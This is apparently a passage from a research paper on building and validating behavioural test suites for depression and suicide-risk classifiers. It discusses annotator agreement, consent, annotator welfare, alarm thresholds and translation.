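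Annotators agree less on mental-health text than on the test cases from Röttger and colleagues. Chhetri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.595 for distress and 0.762 for suicidal thoughts. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two native speakers sorted 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety into categories and agreed on only 51.1% (kappa 0.378). Both studies used existing posts, while Röttger and colleagues wrote their cases to be clear, which must explain part of the difference.

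Clinical training doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies. The reliability of the ratings was between 0.087 and 0.295, where 1 is perfect, and the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Through interviews, the researchers traced the disagreement to different clinical philosophies, so averaging the ratings would only have hidden it.

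Judging what a post says seems to be easier than judging how to reply. Krishnan and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 20 posts from a suicide forum using the same written definitions, and their ratings of each post differed by at most one level on a four-level severity scale. With only 20 posts sampled, larger disagreements could still occur on up to about 14% of posts.

### A validation procedure

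A tester could adapt HateCheck's method to depression as follows.

1. **Define the question.** State whose symptoms count, over what period, and whether the label describes the text or the person.
2. **Ask clinicians to write the expectation.** They should give a label, a direction or "nothing", with a reason, before anyone runs a model. A small pilot helps. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), all of two clinicians' pilot disagreements on one safety check came from two unsettled definitions, which one of the clinicians later settled in writing.
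3. **Collect blind judgments.** At least five people should read each edited text without seeing the intended answer, the model's output or one another's judgments. For a directional test, show both versions in random order and ask which gives stronger evidence of the symptom.
4. **Allow "cannot tell".** In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), most disagreements between two psychiatrists were about whether a clinical note contained enough information.
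5. **Apply a rule chosen in advance.** Keep a case if at least four of five people agree with the clinicians. Otherwise, drop it together with its matched statement or denial.
6. **Give some disputed cases a range.** If readers split between mild and moderate, the model passes with either answer.
7. **Report every case dropped**, with the reason.

The "cannot tell" option also makes agreement by chance less likely. If five people guessed at random between two answers, at least four would match the intended one 19% of the time. With three answers, this would happen 4.5% of the time.

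Dropping every disputed case leaves a suite that contains only clear language. HateCheck, for example, does not test how models handle jokes. In text about depression, readers will disagree most about hints and exaggerations, which are also hard for a screening tool to classify. Keeping these cases in a separate set, with a range of acceptable answers, is better than discarding them. Similarly, the two clinicians in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* agreed to use the more experienced one's label as the reference, but they kept the other's label as an alternative and recalculated the results with it.

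This procedure would replace the model-based screening that shaped DECK's symptom statements. People can do this work, since annotators recovered most of the intended answers in EviDial.

### Real posts, invented texts and consent

Invented texts don't expose anyone's private life, but DECK's test cases are real tweets and interview utterances with small edits. Novikova and Shkaruta describe the cases as synthetic, although only the added sentences are. Anyone could find out who wrote a tweet by searching for the unedited part. A tester can avoid this by publishing the added sentences and the editing code without the edited texts.

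Invented texts tend to be tidier than real ones, so the tester has to plan for variety. Jafari and colleagues wrote prompts for every combination of three levels of severity and three levels of directness, and psychiatrists supervised the definitions of severity. A depression test suite designed the same way would include indirect statements of serious symptoms and blunt statements of mild ones.

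Real posts are still useful for checking results from invented texts. People who post publicly haven't necessarily agreed to a mental-health assessment, and Novikova and Shkaruta warn that accurate models could reveal a person's diagnosis without their consent. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) recommends datasets from people who knowingly donate their posts and clinical information.

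Researchers who must use existing posts can limit exposure. Milintsevich and colleagues paraphrased the examples in their paper and released their annotations without the posts, which other researchers have to request from PRIMATE's creators. Interview datasets such as DAIC-WOZ come with a licence agreement, which testers should check before sending transcripts to a commercial language model, since that may count as sharing the data.

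### Writing and reading suicidal content

Someone has to write a test suite's suicidal statements, and several people have to read them. Each HateCheck annotator labelled about 2,000 cases. Röttger and colleagues paid them £16 an hour, 50% above the local living wage, and also paid for training and meetings. Fair pay doesn't prevent distress, so annotators of suicidal content should know what they will read before they agree, and should be able to skip texts or stop without losing pay. Short sessions, a mix of suicidal and neutral texts, and access to a counsellor would also help. If the texts are recent real posts, the team needs a plan for responding to any that suggest immediate danger.

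Using templates can reduce the number of texts annotators need to read. HateCheck's 3,901 cases came from 460 templates and 406 individually written texts, so annotators could have judged 866 texts by reading only one example of each template. They might then have missed a template that fails with one particular word, so they would also have needed to read a random sample of the other cases. The test statements don't need detail. For example, a statement can test whether a model recognises suicidal thoughts without mentioning a method.

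Language models can write some of this material, and researchers have used them to write suicidal texts for DeepSuiMind, but providers restrict what their models will do. Alotaibi, Sas and Rahmani (2026), in *A Large Language Model–Based System for Depression Symptom Identification*, chose GPT-3.5 for their first system because newer models had stricter limits on fine-tuning with self-harm content. A model that refuses to write only the most serious texts would leave a test suite with too many mild cases. Testers should count these refusals and ask clinicians to write the missing texts. If the model under test refuses to classify a text, they should report that separately, because a refusal is neither "depressed" nor "non-depressed".

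### Whether to publish a suite

Publishing test cases lets other people find mistakes in them. Röttger and colleagues released all of HateCheck's cases and annotations, including the cases they had rejected. Novikova and Shkaruta printed their sentences in full, so readers can see that "My family is happy I am alive" is a poor denial of suicidal thoughts.

A public test suite can end up in the training data of later models, which may then memorise the tests. This is a stronger reason to keep some tests private than the risk of misuse, because short symptom statements give little help to anyone who wants to misuse them. A sensible compromise is to publish the rules, the code and one set of invented texts, and to keep a second set of new wordings private. Researchers who need the real posts can apply for access.

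### Missed cases and false alarms

Novikova and Shkaruta point out that a missed case can delay or prevent help and, at worst, end in suicide. They mention loss of trust in the technology as a harm of false alarms. Chhetri and colleagues add that false alarms may stigmatise people and overload the staff who check the alarms.

Suppose a missed case costs *C_M*, a false alarm costs *C_F*, and *p* is the true probability that a person needs help. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C_F*, and staying silent has an expected cost of *pC_M*. Raising the alarm is better when:

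*p* > *C_F* / (*C_F* + *C_M*)

If missing a case of depression is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for flagging a text should be a predicted probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5. The right cut-off depends on what happens after a text is flagged, since showing someone a helpline number does far less harm than sending the police. Before using this rule, the tester has to calibrate the softmax output so that it matches real frequencies.

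The number of false alarms also depends on how common the problem is. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) therefore projects its results to different rates of crisis messages. The table does the same for 10,000 messages and a hypothetical model with 90% recall and 90% specificity.

| Crisis messages | Found | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
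| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8% |

If 1% of 10,000 messages are real crises and staff can check only 300 alarms, a model that catches 90 of the 100 crises can raise at most 210 false alarms among the 9,900 ordinary messages. That requires a specificity of about 97.9%, which testers have to measure on a random sample of real messages.

Behavioural tests can set separate minimum standards for missed cases and false alarms. A tester might require a model to flag at least 99% of explicit suicidal statements and to leave at least 95% of quotations and exaggerations unflagged. The model should have to meet both standards. With a single pass rate for all cases, a model that flagged everything would score 80% on a suite in which 80% of the cases were suicidal statements.

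### Translation and culture

DECK is for English only. Novikova and Shkaruta note that researchers have validated the PHQ-9 in several languages, but a validated questionnaire doesn't make a translated test sentence valid. "I feel down", translated word for word, may mean nothing. In French, a test of tiredness would also reveal the writer's gender to the model, because "I am tired" is *je suis fatigué* for a man and *je suis fatiguée* for a woman.

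*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) dealt with such problems by having expert native speakers adapt the English cases to ten languages. These experts could change idioms and depart from a literal translation. The project dropped two tests with no equivalent in most of the languages and made separate template slots for gender and grammatical case. Three native speakers then checked each of the 36,582 cases.

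The annotators disagreed more than they had in English. The language experts decided that most of the disagreement came from people misapplying the guidelines, so the team kept every case and published the individual labels. Overruling annotators would be harder to defend in a depression suite, because their disagreement might reflect real differences in how people express distress. Alotaibi and colleagues consulted mental-health practitioners, who raised such differences as a concern about text-based assessment. Even in English, some groups show no link between using the word "I" and depression.

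For a new language, clinicians who speak it should therefore start from the symptom, write what a local person would say, and repeat the blind validation. Testers should also report results for each language separately. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues caution that their own results are not strictly comparable across languages because the test cases are not literal translations.
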